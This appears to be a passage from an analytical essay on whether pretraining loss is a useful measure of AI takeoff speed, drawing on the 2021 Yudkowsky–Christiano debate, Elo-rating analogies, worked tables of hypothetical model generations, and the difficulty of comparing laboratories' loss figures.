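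Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found an ability on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One event at these odds is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and neither man could have predicted it by extending the Penn Treebank trend.

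### Go had a finishing line

Vaniver, a commenter in the thread, compared language models with Go programs. If GPT-3 was the first language model that a company could sell, revenue from such models was zero for years and then suddenly rose, while the loss fell smoothly. To forecast that revenue from the loss, someone would have had to know in advance how low the loss must be for a model to be worth paying for. People had that kind of knowledge about Go programs, because the programs' Elo ratings could be plotted on the same graph as those of human professionals.

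Elo ratings turn the odds of winning into points, with 400 points for each factor of ten. A hypothetical program starts 800 points below a professional and gains 200 points a year.

| Year | Rating compared with the professional | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 3 | −200 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | even | 50% |
| 5 | +200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
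| 6 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

An observer who saw only the results would see the program go from hardly ever winning to hardly ever losing, but the ratings would have made it possible to predict the year of that change by the end of year 2. This forecast assumes that the rating trend continues, and in real Go it did not continue by itself. Gwern noted that the older search methods had stalled well short of the best humans, and it took a new approach, AlphaGo, to beat them.

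Pretraining loss has no threshold against which to measure takeoff. The loss of a human reader can't serve as one because, as far as anyone can measure human loss, small models got below it while still writing badly.

Barnett fairly replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue on a particular day, and that the curve afterwards is usually smooth. Vaniver largely agreed about revenue but thought that the starts and stops of trends are the informative part. He also thought that a forecaster who understands the Penn Treebank trend line can easily come to believe that they also understand economics or computer security.

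### Four claims that loss has to satisfy

Measuring takeoff by loss requires assuming that loss covers everything a model might do, that it changes smoothly, that a lower loss means more ability, and that equal falls in loss bring equal gains in ability. Some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) attributes the success of language models partly to Alan Turing's observation that almost any challenge for a machine can be posed as text. A single score for humanlike text can therefore reflect competence in a huge range of fields. Pretraining loss does reflect this range, but common kinds of text dominate the average, and the loss doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining.

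Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but takeoff happens over time. By Forethought's figures, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the one before. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a step of that size removes nearly half of the reducible loss. Edouard Harris, another commenter in the 2021 thread, thought these large steps were the real source of surprise. Abilities rise along S-shaped curves, so a developer who scales up in big steps can land halfway up a curve with a single model. He thought this had happened with GPT-3's arithmetic, where the curve was continuous but nobody had trained the models that would have shown its lower half.

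Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) speculate in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls. Their evidence is an S-shaped curve relating scores on the MMLU exam to loss. But they had no measured losses, so they calculated each model's loss from its size and training data using the scaling law. The curve therefore shows only that bigger training runs got better scores. Among models trained on the same data, there is good direct evidence that average scores over many tests improve steadily as loss falls, but the evidence for individual tests is much patchier.

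**Equal steps.** This claim is the weakest, and a statement about the *speed* of progress depends on it.

### Ranks and equal steps

Finishing places in a race are a ranking scale. The gap between first and second might be a tenth of a second or ten minutes, so subtracting one place from another doesn't measure a difference in speed. Degrees Celsius have equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30.

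Loss measures prediction in equal steps, since a fall of 0.01 nats per token saves the same amount of storage when compressing a given text, whatever the starting loss. As a measure of ability, it can at best rank models. Perplexity, the reciprocal of the loss and the logarithm of the loss above the floor all give the same ranking, so the ranking is no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

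How fast AI seems to progress depends on the measure chosen. Forethought measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss and finds, using the 2020 scaling law, that the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore takes about a million times the compute. Returns to compute look very poor on this measure, but the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was obvious to people who used them, and Forethought acknowledges that real-world impact may grow much faster than any technical measure.

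Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same ambiguity in chess. Researchers report that chess programs improve linearly because they measure improvement by Elo rating, which is the logarithm of the odds of winning. The improvement is exponential when measured by the odds themselves, and it is unclear which description is better. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the 2021 debate, gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but a few years later it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate and transforms society.

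*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines one unit of capability as a fall in loss by a factor of *e*, averaged over a set of tasks. Adding a constant to this scale or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the paper's conclusions about growth. This is mathematically convenient, but it gives no reason to think that each unit brings the same gain in what a model can do.

This problem makes at least one published forecast disputable. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, while both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. By their formula, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 nats after a little over three years and shrinks to 0.09 nats after ten. They conclude that small developers will approach the capabilities of the best models. Over the same period, though, the small developer's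 reducible loss goes from 1.9 times the big developer's to 7.2 times, so the same two curves diverge when compared by ratio. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more generally that closely related metrics can give opposite answers about whether a gap, such as the one between the United States and China, is growing or shrinking, and that choosing a metric therefore involves a view about which capabilities matter.

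### Three generations

Suppose a model has three generations, each with ten times the compute of the last, and their losses above the floor are 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10 nats. Suppose also that 100 useful abilities appear once this loss falls below 0.12 nats.

| Measure | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above the floor, in nats | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | slows |
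| Loss as a share of the previous generation's | | 70% | 71% | holds steady |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs for odds of 10 to 1 | 11.5 | 16.4 | 23.0 | speeds up |
| Abilities, out of 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | jumps |

All four rows describe the same models. After generation 2, a forecaster who measured progress by the loss would expect the next improvement to be about a third smaller than the last. That forecast would be right about the loss but wrong about nearly everything a user, an employer or a government would notice.

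The invented threshold does all the work here, so it is worth moving it around.

| Losses at which the 100 abilities appear | Gained by generation 2 | Gained by generation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.10 | 60 | 40 |
| Spread evenly over compute, on a logarithmic scale | about 50 | about 50 |
| All just below 0.15 | 100 | 0 |
| All just below 0.12 | 0 | 100 |

The loss reading is correct in the top row. Treating equal falls in loss as equal gains in ability assumes that abilities are spread evenly along the loss axis, which no one has shown. Researchers have found a few loss thresholds at which abilities appear, but only after training models that crossed them.

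The jump would also be less abrupt for the developer than for the public, who would see only the two releases. By the scaling law, the loss reaches 0.12 at about 2.7 times the compute of generation 2, so a medium-sized trial run would reveal the abilities to the developer early. The time between releases depends on the pace of scaling. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimate that compute rises fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, for a combined factor of twelve. At that rate, a tenfold step takes about eleven months.

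The choice among these readings depends on what people want a takeoff forecast for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces one definition of takeoff to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who measured it as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. He counted minutes to days as fast and decades to centuries as slow. People on Christiano's side of the debate care about whether change will be visible early enough for safety measures and governance to adapt. Both concerns are about what AI systems can do, so both require the bottom row of the first table. Loss can help date a jump once someone knows the threshold, but it cannot show that a jump is coming.

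A model's attention patterns might give early warning of a new ability. The pattern that *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used as an early warning for copying also formed before the ability in two other public model families. In OLMo-1, the pattern had formed by 8 billion training tokens and the ability by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the pattern had formed by 1 billion and the ability by 21 billion, so the warning was about five times as long.

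Other measures of takeoff also have defects. Economic output, Christiano's choice, depends partly on how fast people adopt AI. Capabilities could advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy barely changed. Yudkowsky expected roughly this, partly because he thought regulators would delay products such as self-driving cars. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This scale tracks ability more closely than loss does, and it includes the effects of post-training. Its units are still a construction, however, and a particular dangerous ability could appear suddenly even if the best models kept gaining a steady 0.55 units a year.

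### What an explosion would look like on a loss graph

Some forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research enough to fit several years of progress into one. Ord asks when such an acceleration would appear on any measure, and answers that two measures agree about whether growth goes to infinity if each rises without limit whenever the other does. This holds for a quantity and its logarithm, but not for a quantity that grows without limit and one that has a ceiling. In Ord's example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite, which means only that its reliability has reached 100 percent.

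The loss above the floor also fails the test, because it cannot fall below zero. This table starts from a loss 0.14 nats above the floor and assumes that effective compute grows twelvefold in an ordinary year.

| Progress packed into one year | Growth in effective compute | Loss above the floor at the end | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary year | 12 times | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 2 ordinary years | 144 times | 0.065 | 0.075 |
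| 10 ordinary years | 62 billion times | 0.003 | 0.137 |

If a decade of progress happened in a single year, the loss curve would be about three times as steep as normal. No intelligence explosion could lower the loss by more than 0.14. A forecaster could plot the logarithm of the gap between the loss and its floor, and the fall in the last row would then be ten times as large as in the first. But this would require knowing the floor far more accurately than anyone does.

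### Loss figures that nobody outside can use

Barnett could draw his graph in 2021 because developers still reported results on a shared public test. Four years later, Gundlach and colleagues had to infer losses from a formula. They also had no estimates of training compute for recent commercial models, so they used parameter counts, which were available only for models with public weights. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the evidence behind such forecasts and found that few records connect a system's resources to its capabilities, that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale, and that many data points come from a handful of sources.

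Outsiders can rarely measure a commercial model's loss themselves, because they need the base model's probability for every token of a text they choose, and companies generally sell access to the post-trained model instead. OpenAI published a loss curve for GPT-4, but the loss was measured on the company's internal code, so nobody else can test a rival model on the same text.

Even if every laboratory published its loss, the numbers would not be comparable, because laboratories use different test text. Suppose two companies' models both have a loss of 0.40 bits per byte on code and 0.70 on prose. If the first company's private test text is 30 percent code and the second's is 10 percent, the first would report 0.61 and the second 0.67. At 4.5 bytes per token, that difference is about 0.19 nats per token, nearly twice the improvement across all three generations in the scenario above. The same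 problem occurs within one company whenever it changes its test text between models.

A fixed public test avoids this problem, but public text ends up in training data. GPT-3's developers left out a second standard test, the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, for that reason. Newly collected text would work better if companies agreed to run their base models on it.

### Checking that scaling continues

Most of these difficulties disappear inside a laboratory. The developer knows the compute, controls the test text and can train small models with the same recipe, so it can forecast the loss of a large run and compare the result. Suppose generation 3 in the scenario came out at 0.12 nats above the floor instead of 0.10. By the scaling law, the run would have performed as if it had used less than a third of its compute. This would be a clear sign of a fault in the run or a break in the trend, and the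 developer would see it before testing the model on any task.

In 2021 the two sides were closest on why GPT-3 mattered. Gwern thought it was important because the trend had continued when so many expected it to fail, and Christiano said much the same. Christiano also expected the trend to bend eventually, because loss can't fall below the entropy of text. A loss above the forecast curve is therefore a sign that scaling has stopped working, but shrinking gains alone are not.

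Another commenter compared the loss curve with Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors on a chip. People could see from a graph of transistor density that much more computing power was coming, which was worth knowing even though nobody could have predicted the iPhone from it. Engineers found out what the extra power was good for as they went along.

Loss also works well as a fixed target. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs by the compute each needed to reach a given loss, and researchers can compare training methods from different years in the same way. The result is a ratio of compute, so loss need not be a scale with equal steps. Gundlach and colleagues cite one such estimate, that better algorithms double the effect of a given amount of compute about every eight months.
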